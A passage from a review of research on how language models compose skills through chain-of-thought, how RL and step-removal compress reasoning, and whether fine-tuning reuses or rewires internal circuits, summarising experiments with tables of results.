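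*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* comes closer to a theory of learning. In it, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) consider a model that learns from separate steps and then has to complete a chain of T steps. If each step has k tokens, Rᵢ is the model's expected loss on step i, and B is the largest possible loss, then

loss on the final answer ≤ (Bk / ln 2) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T).

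The reasoning is that a wrong final answer requires a first wrong step, and until then the model's context contains only correct text. The factor multiplying the sum does not depend on the number of steps, although the sum can grow as steps are added.

The theorem assumes that the text before each step contains everything needed to determine that step, and that the training steps resemble those in the chain. A low loss on the steps therefore requires choosing the right operation and applying it to the right string. Knowing how to reverse and how to double a string is not enough to meet this condition.

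### The circuit after training on written steps

Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, repeated the invented-facts experiment that had revealed second copies of facts in the upper layers. This time, they trained the model to write the bridge before the answer. For (Alice, boss, city), it had to output "Bob" and then "Paris". Within about 4,000 training steps, the 8-layer model answered new questions about practised facts almost perfectly. It also learned to answer questions about isolated facts, which a model without written steps never did.

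Yao and colleagues traced the circuit with the same methods as before. In the first pass, the lower layers look up "Bob", and the upper layers carry the result to the output. The bridge becomes readable at layer 3 for practised facts and at layer 5 for isolated ones. In the second pass, the model combines the written "Bob" with "city" and no longer uses the states at "Alice" and "boss". They describe this two-stage circuit as reusing the model's weights. Even a two-layer model learned such a circuit, and after 20,000 training steps it correctly answered 99.4 percent of the questions about isolated facts.

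The isolated facts are good evidence of reuse. In training, "Bob's city is Paris" appeared only as (Bob, city), never as the second step of a chain. In the written chain, "city" comes before "Bob", so the model has to recall the fact from the same two tokens in the opposite order. It could not have memorised the fact in that order, so it must be using weights that store the single fact. Practice on other chains presumably taught it to look up facts in either order.

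Yao and colleagues also ran the layers twice with a blank token in place of the written bridge. They could still read the correct final answer from the state at the blank, so the same layers could carry out both lookups without text between them.

But the circuit did not extend to longer chains. A model trained on single facts and two-hop chains failed on three-hop chains, although its training had covered every lookup. It succeeded when Yao and colleagues split each question in two, for example by asking (Alice, boss, city) and then (Bob, city, mayor). When they added three-hop chains to the training data, accuracy rose above 90 percent for both practised and isolated facts, and the circuit gained a third stage.

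The position of the relations may explain the failure. In a two-hop question, the relation for the second lookup comes just before the written "Bob". In (Alice, boss, city, mayor), "mayor" comes just before it, but the second lookup needs "city". A rule that selects the relation just before "Bob" would work for two hops but select the wrong relation here, even though the lookup itself needs no change.

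### Control also has to come from somewhere

The three-hop failure supports an objection to the idea that chain-of-thought composes skills outside the weights. Text can record the result of each step, but the network still has to decide which function to apply, which string to apply it to, and when to stop. In g(f("abc")), for example, g appears first, but the model has to start with f. After writing "cba", it must apply g to that string and not to "abc", and after "ccbbaa" it must stop.

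Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, separated these decisions from the operations. Their small transformers learned relations between lettered quantities, such as B = A + 1 and C = B + 2. The training texts contained only fragments of the full chain, mixed with unrelated letters that had random values. One text might contain A = 100, Z = 3, B = 101 and H = 1. In the test, the models had to write out the whole chain, starting from a value for A.

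With no example in the prompt, the models gave the correct value for each letter when the text before it was correct, but they almost never produced the letters in the right order. A single worked example with different numbers raised accuracy sharply, even though the example's full sequence of letters had never appeared in training. So the models could already do the additions and needed the prompt only for the order. Training did little to teach them the order, since unrelated letters could appear anywhere in a text.

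Yin and Wang also found that the network uses induction heads to copy the order of the letters from the example, then uses attention to fetch the value needed to calculate the next one. To check this, they replaced one earlier value at a time and tried to decode the replacement from the model's state. In the test chains, they succeeded 74 to 82 percent of the time for the value that the calculation needed and less than 5 percent for the others. The smallest network that solved the task almost perfectly had two layers with two heads each. With one head per layer, accuracy on whole chains was 77 percent. The fragments also had to be at least about 30 percent as long as the full chain.

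Pretrained language models can have a similar problem. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on written solutions to two separate tasks, finding the next letter of the alphabet and multiplying a letter's character code. When a problem required both, the model always wrote the multiplication and never combined it with the other solution. Its accuracy on these combined problems was 3.6 percent.

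The remedy was to put strings of random letters, enclosed in tags, before some of the training solutions, so that the model practised starting a solution after other text. Afterwards, 99 percent of its answers used both kinds of solution, and accuracy rose to 96.3 percent. However, the test procedure inserted one tag to begin the first solution and another to begin the second, so the model did not have to decide how many steps to write. The effect also varied by task. For joining letters and then multiplying, the share of answers that used both solutions rose from 32 to 81 percent, but accuracy rose only from 72 to 74 percent.

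### How general is the control?

A defender of the original argument can accept that the network needs some control and reply that it is small, works for many different skills and often exists already. The best mechanistic evidence comes from Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, who trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. The models read a sequence and wrote a series of states, each of which depended on the previous state and the next input:

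sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ).

For parity, F adds the new digit to the running total and keeps only whether the result is odd or even, so the input 1, 0, 1, 1 gives the states 1, 1, 0, 1. The head in the first layer finds the marker at the end of the input. The head in the second layer uses the marker's position to locate and fetch the next input. The previous state is already available because it is the token the model just wrote. The second MLP block then computes F.

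The attention pattern does not depend on F. To test whether another task could use it, Cabannes and colleagues trained a model to copy its input and then retrained only the second MLP block on parity. Accuracy reached 100 percent, so the routing learned for copying also worked for parity without any change. But the task makes control easy, because the model takes the inputs in order and applies the same operation every time, so it never has to read an expression to find out which operation comes next.

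In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied models that had to make such a choice. They found that, similarly, attention layers select an operation and MLP blocks execute it. Writing intermediate results helped the models with unseen combinations. Yet if the training data favoured certain orders of operations, the models failed on some of the others, so their control was not completely general.

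Liang and colleagues tested control in a pretrained model, Qwen3-4B, using five operations on strings of symbols, such as reversing, duplicating and rotating. At each step, the model wrote the new string and a list of the operations still to do. The table shows percent accuracy by problem length. The two kinds of training problem contained about the same total number of steps.

| Training problems | Model writes steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
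|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Yes | 92 | 63 | 36 | 22 |
| Three steps | Yes | 99 | 96 | 89 | 79 |
| One step | No | 11 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Three steps | No | 76 | 30 | 11 | 5 |

After fine-tuning on only single steps, the model solved 92 percent of three-step problems, so most of the control needed for short chains must have come from pretraining. But in the string experiment by Yuan and colleagues, a model trained only on single functions failed on most pairs. The written list of remaining operations may explain some of the difference, though the models and functions also differed.

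The control was less reliable on longer problems. If the model had been equally reliable at every step, 92 percent accuracy on three-step problems would imply about 77 percent on nine-step problems, but it reached only 22 percent. About 1,660 three-step examples raised that to 79 percent.

Those examples did not have to include every operation. In another version, Liang and colleagues left one operation out of all the multi-step training problems and taught it only in single steps. Accuracy on nine-step problems was still 67 to 87 percent, depending on which operation they left out. If each of the five operations was equally likely at every step of the test problems, only about 13 percent of the problems would lack any given one. The model must therefore have used the excluded operation inside chains without having practised it there.

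Written steps can also provide some of the control, such as keeping track of which operations remain. When Liang and colleagues removed the remaining operations and the current input from the written steps, average accuracy fell from 97 to 96 percent on three-step tasks but from 85 to 68 percent on seven-step tasks. Without this record, the model had to work out its place in the chain from the original request and the steps so far.

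The experiments support the reply for pretrained models and short chains, where a small amount of practice is enough for many operations. However, the transformers that Yao and colleagues and Cabannes and colleagues trained from scratch had to learn control, which was a new mechanism in those networks. Qwen3-4B already had some of it before fine-tuning, which may only have made it reliable. Neither kind of model needed a second copy of g.

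### Does the answer depend on the written step?

All of this assumes that the model uses the step it writes. The small models that Yao and colleagues trained do, since their second lookup starts from the written "Bob" and ignores "Alice". Larger models may reach the answer in other ways. In the experiment with asterisks and hash signs, the model that wrote "Shrink Disrespect #" then answered "Respect Grow". It could have applied both operations to the written step, or it could have ignored that step and swapped the original words, "Grow Respect".

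Results on mathematics problems are similarly hard to interpret. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on worked solutions in which they had corrupted the equations, by replacing results with dots or making them wrong. They left the surrounding words and the final answers correct. Even when they corrupted all the equations, the model solved 68.8 percent of the test problems, compared with 69.4 percent after training on correct solutions. It evidently did not need correct equations in fine-tuning to learn how to use written steps. This result does not show whether the model's answers depended on the equations it wrote during the test. Testing that would require altering those equations before the model continued.

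A model needs its written steps only if the calculation is too long for one pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) estimates how long a calculation can fit in one pass. It counts simple operations, such as adding two numbers, that must follow one another, and treats operations that can run in parallel as one. For Gemma 3 models at their maximum input length, the upper bound ranged from 4,490 operations for the model with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The real limits may be much lower, and nobody knows how many such operations a step like reversing a string takes, but the bounds leave room for short chains within a single pass. GPT-6 Astra can follow up to ten chained lookups without writing anything, possibly because it reuses its layers. If such a model writes "cba" before "ccbbaa",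 it may not have needed that step to find the answer.

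## Can training compress a chain of steps into one new step?

If training teaches a model to write one step where it used to write two, the network has to do internally the work that it used to spread over the text. Researchers have produced this compression either by RL under a length limit or by deleting written steps from the training data a few at a time.

### A grammar with a length limit

In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial grammar with 20 letters. Each letter has one to three longer strings that can replace it. This replacement is called an expansion, and the reverse is a contraction. No two letters share a string, so each string contracts to only one letter. The pretraining data consisted of random chains of expansions and contractions that applied one rule at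 a time.

For RL, the researchers made each problem by repeatedly expanding a single letter into a long word, which the model had to contract back to that letter in written steps. Each step contains the current word, the rule and the new word, and the whole answer can have at most 256 tokens. A solution that applies one rule per step fits within this limit at difficulty 1, but is one contraction too long at difficulty 2, two too long at difficulty 3, and so on. Above difficulty 1, a model can therefore succeed only if at least one of its steps does more than a single rule allows. RL used difficulties 1 to 3, and the tests went up to 6.

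The reward depended on the format of the answer and its last letter, not on whether the steps followed the grammar, so Abdulsalam and colleagues audited every step the model wrote. The table shows how they classified contractions, using the rules ae → c, bc → a and dff → b.

| Type | What the step does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Applies one rule | ae → c |
| Macro | Applies several rules in sequence, each to the result of the last | bae → a (by way of bc) |
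| Parallel | Applies independent rules to different parts of the word | dffae → bc |
| Spurious | Anything else | bae → d |

Only the macro is a composition in the sense of g(f(x)), because the second rule needs the "c" that the first one produces.

### How the macros developed

The pretrained model solved no problems at difficulties 4 and 5, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After RL, the model solved problems at both levels with 16 attempts. The length limit explains part of this difference because it rules out the only kind of solution shown in pretraining.

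Early in RL, successful answers consisted mostly of primitive contractions. Macros became more common from about iteration 5,000 and overtook primitive contractions at about 12,500. Parallel contractions came later. The model discovered new macro rules fastest around iteration 10,000, and by the end it was mostly reusing macros from earlier checkpoints.

This also depended on pretraining. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied a weight that made contractions more likely during pretraining. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, the chance of a contraction is 1 in 4 with a weight of 1 and 4 in 7 with a weight of 4. After pretraining with low weights, RL never reliably produced macros or parallel contractions. Another model was pretrained on about as many contractions as with a weight of 2, but with fewer in a row, and it did no better than the model with a weight of 1. RL seems to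 have needed pretraining that included consecutive contractions, much as Qu's models needed a few worked compositions.

### Why RL kept the valid shortcuts

Rejection fine-tuning on the same problems also produced macros, but fewer than RL did, and the model reused them less. The fine-tuned model wrote many more spurious contractions, and their share stayed high throughout training, so RL's advantage did not come from trying more shortcuts.

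To explain it, Abdulsalam and colleagues consider some feature of an answer, such as a particular shortcut. Suppose the model samples G answers to a problem and n of them succeed. The feature appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Their RL method, GRPO, subtracts the average reward, n/G, from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Each success then gets a weight of √((G − n)/n) and each failure −√(n/(G − n)). Adding up the weights of the answers with the feature gives

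[k⁺(G − n) − k⁻n] / √(n(G − n)).

The denominator is always positive, so the numerator determines whether the feature becomes more or less common. With eight answers and two successes, a valid macro that appears in both successes and one failure gets 2 × 6 − 1 × 2 = 10, so RL reinforces it. A spurious contraction that appears in one success and five failures gets 1 × 6 − 5 × 2 = −4, so RL suppresses it. (The experiments used four answers per problem.)

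Rejection fine-tuning discards the six failures. In the second case, one of its two training examples contains the spurious contraction, which the model learns to imitate along with the useful steps. Models in the string-function experiments could have learned to skip steps in the same way.

But the missing failures cannot be the whole explanation. The spurious contraction appears in six of the eight answers but only half of the successful ones, so imitating the successes should also make it rarer on average. Abdulsalam and colleagues prove that, with unlimited samples and very small updates, both methods change the model in the same direction. So the difference must come from small samples and repeated rounds of imitation, in which invalid steps from chance successes can build up. Their formula also leaves out parts of the RL method that limit the size of each update. Running RL without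 the negative weights on failures would test the explanation more directly.

### Shortcuts that work on new expressions

In the grammar, each macro is a fixed string, so the model could have memorised it. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which Qwen3-4B had to simplify Boolean circuits. For example, A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) simplifies to A. The symbol ⊕ (exclusive or) is true only when its two inputs differ, so B ⊕ B is always false, written 0. A primitive solution first replaces B ⊕ B with 0 and then simplifies A ⊕ 0 to A. A macro goes from the original expression to A in one step.

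The researchers replaced the names of the operations with arbitrary tokens and taught the model their meanings through SFT on single simplifications only. RL then rewarded correct final answers of at most 128 tokens. After SFT, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solutions fit within the limit, but it rarely solved longer ones even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits that were one, two, three and four steps too long, respectively, with 16 attempts. Every step in these solutions was valid, and every solution contained at least one macro.

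The next table shows how often the model used four macros correctly on test circuits where they applied. X and Y stand for any expression, ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not".

| Macro | Needed during RL | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The variable names changed from circuit to circuit, so the model cannot have memorised particular strings. It also used a macro that RL had never required. However, the first three macros all remove a part that is always true or always false, so the model may have learned a general rule for deleting such parts without working out the intermediate value.

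Qwen3-4B may also have learned these identities in pretraining and mapped the arbitrary tokens to the operations they stand for. The last row is some evidence against this, since the model never used that identity even though it is standard in logic textbooks, but RL gave no incentive to use it.

### Removing the written steps

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained models to write out every step of a multiplication, such as 48 + 360 for 12 × 34, before the answer. They then deleted tokens from the beginning of the written steps, a few more in each round of training, until only the answer remained. GPT-2 Small learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers this way with 99 percent accuracy. The same model trained without written steps from the start reached 29 percent on four-digit numbers and zero on nine-digit ones. An earlier method, which trained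 one model to reproduce the internal states of another that wrote its steps, reached only 10 percent on five-digit numbers.

The steps for solving word problems were harder to compress. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Mistral 7B solved 68 percent with written steps, 51 percent after the steps were removed, and 38 percent when trained to answer directly. For Phi-3 the figures were 74, 31 and 28 percent, so it lost almost all the benefit of the steps once they were removed.

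After such training, the network does not necessarily carry out the steps it used to write. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined a two-layer model that had learned four-digit multiplication through the gradual removal of written steps. Attention heads in the first layer combine pairs of digits and store the results at earlier token positions. The second layer collects the pairs that contribute to each digit of the answer. For the tens digit of 12 × 34, these are 2 × 3 and 1 × 4. The written solution would instead multiply 12 by 4 and then by 30, so the model seems to have replaced a calculation by rows with one by columns.

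Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, asked whether the old steps reappear in successive layers. Their models kept a running total modulo some number. For example, modulo 3, the inputs 2, 2, 1 give the totals 2, 1, 2. After the researchers removed the intermediate totals, four-layer models could often give the final total for as many as 25 inputs, and even some one-layer models succeeded on such tasks. With the number of parameters held roughly constant, wider models did better than deeper ones. These results point to a parallel shortcut, such as adding all the inputs first (2 + 2 + 1 = 5) and taking the remainder once.

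As the researchers removed more of the written steps, accuracy fell on inputs with unusual sums. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that an MLP block that used to combine two numbers now has to combine many at once, and learns to do so only for typical inputs. If so, the block performs a new operation. They also prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn to compute parity directly after training on written steps. In that proof, only the attention weights change, and they learn to send all the relevant bits to the MLP block together. This is rerouting, but it works because the researchers gave the block an operation that handles any number of bits.

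Other arrangements are possible. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer model to find the parity of 16 bits, removing about half of the remaining chain-of-thought steps at each stage. Each layer learned to combine pairs of results from the layer below. But the researchers chose in advance which positions each layer would update, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training would produce the same layout.

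Compression does not necessarily harm performance on unfamiliar problems. In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on a mixture of complete and shortened solutions. The models took fewer steps without losing accuracy and did as well or better on problems outside the training domain. Tsilivis and colleagues also found that models trained on a mixture could still write full solutions, which worked better on unusual inputs.

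Some more recent methods remove only part of the text. *INTACT* (2026) trains a model to encode its first few steps internally and write out the rest, while the original network stays frozen. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026) used no written steps, even at the start of training. Its models had to choose the next step of a proof by searching ahead for the option that led to the goal. When the required search grew gradually longer during training, Qwen3-0.6B reached 98 percent accuracy on problems that required looking up to 256 steps ahead. It reached 45 percent when trained with the same amount of computation on the full range of lengths from the start. Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, so it cannot have used a separate layer for each step.

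Progress slowed as training continued. The fitted curves level off at 51 steps for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and at 235 for one with 2.8 billion. With equal computation, a 1.4-billion-parameter model reached 63 steps when it started from pretrained weights and 23 when it started from random ones. The pretrained model may have reused existing mechanisms, but pretrained weights could also be an easier starting point for learning new ones.

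### A new connection or a stored result?

When a model writes bae → a, it does in one step what previously took it two. This suggests that RL changed the weights rather than only teaching the model to write out its existing steps more reliably. But Abdulsalam and colleagues audited only the model's outputs, so RL may have connected the components that contract "ae" to those that contract "bc", or it may have stored bae → a as a new rule.

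The model could easily store a rule in the grammar. With 20 letters, a random guess at the result is right about once in 20 attempts, and RL could reinforce a correct guess until the model remembered it. Writing a single step also takes several forward passes, so the model could compute "c" while copying "bae" and use the "c" a few tokens later.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used methods that could help answer the question. They studied a model that replaces written steps with six internal vectors. One task was to multiply a running value by each new number and add 1, modulo 50, so that 3, 4, 5 gives 13 and then 16. They could decode the intermediate value (13 here) from the vectors. When they replaced the early vectors with those from a problem with a different intermediate value but the same last number, the answer changed accordingly. With four or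 more steps, however, they could usually decode only the last one or two intermediate values.

The first test for the macro bae → a would be to look for "c" while the model writes the step and replace it with another letter. Suppose the grammar also contains bd → k, and the model has never practised a macro that uses this rule. If replacing "c" with "d" changes the answer to "k", the model is applying its knowledge of single rules to an intermediate result.

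A further test would show whether the model still uses its original components for the second step. Researchers could find the components that contracted "bc" before RL and alter only those, so that "bc" now gives "f". If the macro also starts to give "f", RL connected the first rule to the existing second one. If the macro still gives "a" but replacing "c" changes the answer, the model probably has another copy of the second rule. If neither intervention has an effect and "c" never appears, the model most likely maps "bae" directly to "a".

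## Do fine-tuned models keep the circuits they had before?

Researchers test whether training reuses old components or builds new ones by extracting a model's circuit for a task before and after fine-tuning and comparing the two. In an influential early comparison, the old circuit still worked in the fine-tuned models. Later work found larger changes, especially in the connections between components, but a changed connection can be interpreted in several ways.

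### Finding and comparing circuits

Activation patching, the basic method, replaces one component's output with its output from a corrupted prompt and measures how much the answer changes. Path patching does this for a single connection, changing only what one component receives from another.

A language model can have hundreds of thousands of connections, too many to patch one at a time. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together. If e is the signal along an edge and L measures how far the output has moved, the edge's score is

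|(e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∇L|,

where the gradient ∇L gives the output's sensitivity to small changes in the signal. The sensitivity can be zero at the clean signal and large a little further on, so Wang and colleagues, in their comparison of circuits during fine-tuning, averaged it over five points between the clean and corrupted signals. If a signal changes by 2 and the five gradients are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.2 and the score is 0.4.

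Researchers usually test how much of the model's performance the highest-scoring parts reproduce (their faithfulness) by holding every other component at its average output. They often compare two circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared parts divided by the number of distinct parts across both circuits. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33.

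### The case for reuse

The view that fine-tuning mostly reuses circuits goes back to Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They gave Llama-7B prompts that place seven objects in seven boxes ("The key is in Box A, the cup is in Box B...") and end with "Box A contains the". They used path patching to find a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. "Structure readers" collect information where the prompt first mentions the box. "Position detectors" identify the object's position in the list, and "position transmitters" carry it to the last token. "Value fetchers" then use the position to find the object and copy it.

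Prakash and colleagues ran the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama. They also searched for a new circuit in two of these, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, which had trained on arithmetic and become better at tracking objects, and found one with 175 heads in each. The table shows accuracy in percent for the full models and two of the circuits.

| Model | Further training | Full model | Llama's 72 heads | Goat's 175 heads |
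|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66 | 66 | 77 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67 | 65 | 76 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82 | 73 | 81 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82 | 72 | 79 |

Llama's circuit reproduces 88 to 97 percent of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, while random sets of heads of the same size score almost zero. Goat's circuit roughly contains Llama's, since 54 of the 72 heads in Llama's circuit appear in the same group in Goat's. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened the existing mechanism and added components that do the same work.

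The larger circuits in fine-tuned models are weaker evidence for added components than they appear. Path patching ranks heads but sets no cut-off, so Prakash and colleagues chose how many to start with, using 90 for Llama and 200 for each arithmetic model. They then removed heads that contributed less than 1 percent, which left 72 in Llama. Starting with 200 there too might have left more. Circuits also do not always grow with fine-tuning. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that, on other tasks, ordinary LoRA fine-tuning roughly halved the size of the circuits the same search found.

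The last column of the table is better evidence for reuse. When only Goat's 175 heads operate normally in the original Llama, accuracy rises from 66 to 77 percent without any change to the weights. This is about two-thirds of the gain from arithmetic training. A subset of Llama's heads could therefore already outperform the full model, probably because the other heads interfered. Training may have improved accuracy in a different way, but much of the improvement did not require new operations.

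However, these circuits include only attention heads. Prakash and colleagues left all the MLP blocks in place, so running "Llama's circuit" in Goat still uses Goat's MLP blocks, with every change fine-tuning made to them. A new mechanism in those blocks would not have shown up as a new component.

### Does each head still do the same job?

A head can remain in a circuit while its role changes. To test for this, Prakash and colleagues copied heads' outputs from one prompt to another. Suppose the first prompt places a document, a pot and a cross in three boxes, in that order, and asks what is in the first box. The second does the same with a book, a cup and a computer but asks about the third box. If a group of heads carries the object itself, copying the group's output from the second run into the first should change the answer from "document" to "computer". If the group carries the object's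 position, the answer should become "cross", the third object in the first prompt.

In Llama, all the value fetchers carried the object, and about 70 percent of the position detectors and transmitters carried the position. The same heads played the same roles in the fine-tuned models, where the value fetchers retrieved the object more reliably. Prakash and colleagues named the structure readers after the tokens they attend to, but these heads passed none of the tests, so their role is uncertain even in the original model.

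*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) found that what an attention head attends to is a poor guide to its role. In one task, the model Pythia 1B had to recall which of two people lives in which city. Removing the five heads that attended most selectively to the correct city raised accuracy from 49 to 86 percent, even though those heads had seemed to find the answer.

Even copying a head's output can mislead if the answer shifts for an unrelated reason, so *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) proposes additional controls. One control copies the head's output from a prompt that asks for the same computation in different words, and another copies it from a prompt with the same answer but a different computation. If either control shifts the answer as much as the main test does, the main test does not show that the head carries the choice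 of computation.

### Swapping activations and weights between models

Prakash and colleagues also ran Llama and Goat on the same prompt and replaced the outputs of some of Llama's heads with Goat's. Llama matched Goat's accuracy when given the outputs of Goat's value fetchers, and improved substantially when given those of Goat's position transmitters. The rest of Llama could evidently use the outputs of Goat's heads, so fine-tuning had preserved the format in which the heads pass information.

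But the value fetchers come last in the circuit, and their output carries the answer. Any improvement earlier in the network would reach Llama through that output, even if training had not changed the value fetchers themselves.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, address this problem by copying weights instead of activations. They copy the fine-tuned model's query and output weights into the base model, one attention head at a time, and measure how much of the difference between the models this recovers. If copying a head's activations has a large effect but copying its weights has none, the head is probably passing on a change made elsewhere. They applied the method to instruction following, where it pointed to components in early layers as the source and to heads in middle layers that collect their signals. In Goat, the method could show whether the value fetchers had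 improved or had only received better positions.

Even if a head's new weights matter, they don't necessarily implement a new operation. Query weights help determine where a head attends, so changing them may only make the head apply its old copying operation to a different token. Finding out what the head does with the new input would require a further test, such as the one with the document and the computer.

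Other swaps exchange all or part of the state at one layer. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that copying a small part of a fine-tuned model's state into its base model raised accuracy from 36 to 73 percent. Just 16 directions in the state were enough to recover 91 to 94 percent of the fine-tuned model's performance. The base model's later layers could therefore already produce most of the right answers when given a better input. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports that the opposite swap, inserting the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model, can reverse fine-tuned behaviour. This suggests that the layers after the insertion still process the base model's states as they did before fine-tuning.

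Results from hybrids of two models need careful interpretation, because the mixture doesn't occur when either model runs normally. *Represented but misread* (2026) inserted a fine-tuned model's states into the base model. This lowered the base model's score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model scored −0.04. The drop was far larger than the difference between the two models that the swap was meant to explain.

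### Tasks that the base model does badly

Llama could already solve two-thirds of the box problems, which may have favoured reuse of its existing circuits. Wang and colleagues instead chose arithmetic tasks that their main model, Pythia-1.4B, did poorly on. LoRA fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 18 to about 80 percent on addition and subtraction up to 300, from 16 to 93 percent on number sequences, and from 19 to 93 percent on least common multiples.

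Wang and colleagues extracted a circuit at each of a series of checkpoints during fine-tuning. They calculated the average number of components and of connections that changed between consecutive checkpoints, each as a fraction of the number in the first circuit. By this measure, connections changed two to three times as fast as components. New components appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, connections changed mostly in the middle layers, and the early layers changed little. Connections also changed more than components when the team trained all the weights, and in models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. They conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by reorganising connections.

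The counting method makes components look more stable than edges, so this result is weaker evidence of rerouting than it seems. A component stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its edges does. If training replaces four of a component's ten edges, the component still counts as unchanged. An edge also drops out if its score falls just below the cut-off, even if the network still uses it.

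Judging how much fine-tuning changes a circuit requires knowing how much circuits differ without any training. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) makes this comparison for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number in a prompt to pull an estimate towards it. Base and instruction-tuned versions of two models shared 64 to 66 percent of their top edges. Within a single model, the circuits for low and high numbers shared 66 to 71 percent. By this measure, instruction tuning changed the circuit only slightly more than switching from low numbers to high ones did.

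The two versions' circuits shared two-thirds of their edges, but a circuit from one version did not always work in the other. For low numbers, the base Qwen model's own circuit reproduced 92 percent of the effect under study in that model, while a circuit of the same size from the instruction-tuned version reproduced only 29 percent. The edges that differed could therefore matter more than the shared ones. Circuits transferred better for high numbers.

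Wang and colleagues found some evidence that the changed connections matter. When they gave LoRA more capacity in the five layers where connections had changed most, accuracy on addition and subtraction up to 300 rose to 82.7 percent, compared with 77.5 percent when five random layers got the same extra capacity. This shows that the method found useful layers to train, but not whether the connections or the components mattered, because LoRA can alter both within a layer.

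A more basic difficulty is that "same components, different connections" is compatible with both rerouting and a new mechanism. An edge's score depends on what passes along it, so if component A starts to compute something new and useful, its edge to B can enter the circuit even though the weights connecting them haven't changed. An entire MLP block also counts as one component, so training could store a new operation in a block that was already in the circuit.

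### Building a composed circuit from its parts

Wang and colleagues claim that a union of two arithmetic circuits approximates the circuit for two-step problems, such as (61 − 45) × 45, where the model had to give only the final answer. They base this mainly on how many of the circuits' strongest edges coincide. The table shows the number of edges that each pair of circuits shared.

| Circuits compared | Top 100 | Top 500 | Top 1,000 |
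|---|---|---|---|
| Union and two-step problems | 69 | 259 | 470 |
| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 | 187 | 357 |
| Addition/subtraction and number sequences | 42 | 156 | 286 |

The union has the largest overlap, but the comparison leaves out the overlap between the circuit for two-step problems and the multiplication circuit alone, so we cannot tell how much adding the subtraction circuit increased it. More than half of the top 1,000 edges are outside the union, and these might include the connections between the two steps.

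The choice of corrupted prompts makes the result even harder to interpret. In one example, Wang and colleagues changed (43 − 7) × 21 to (43 − 7) × 88. The two prompts are identical until the last number, so the model computes the same things before that point, and the edges for those computations score zero. If the model subtracts as soon as it has read "43 − 7", the method leaves that subtraction out of the circuit.

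They also used the union to choose which layers to give extra LoRA capacity. The base model solved 0.9 percent of the two-step problems. After training, accuracy was 65.5 percent with layers chosen from the union, 67.2 percent with layers chosen from the two-step circuit, and 62.3 percent with random layers. Choosing layers from the union therefore helped, but most of the improvement came from training itself. A stronger test would be to run the union alone on the two-step problems.

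Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, ran unions of circuits by themselves. They trained a small transformer on ten string operations and their combinations, then searched for the neurons that each operation needed. The circuits for reversing a string and for swapping its first and last letters each used 16 percent of the neuron activations. Their overlap was 0.42, compared with about 0.09 for random sets of that size. Most pairs of operations had overlaps between 0.20 and 0.30.

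Even circuits with a high overlap usually could not do each other's work. The reversal circuit performed only 1 percent of swaps correctly, and the swap circuit 27 percent of reversals. (The overlap also depends on the method: two ways of disabling neurons gave circuits for simple copying with an overlap of just 0.19.)

Some unions of two circuits performed an operation that neither circuit could do alone. Combining the circuit for writing a string twice with the one for reversing it gave 78 percent accuracy on "echo", which repeats the last letter. But echo is not the composition of those operations, since it turns "abc" into "abcc", whereas reversing and writing twice, in either order, gives "cbacba". Accuracy on reversing also fell from 96 to 10 percent in the union. The union of the circuits for swapping and reversing reached 33 percent accuracy on moving the first letter to the end,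 which is not the composition of its two operations either.

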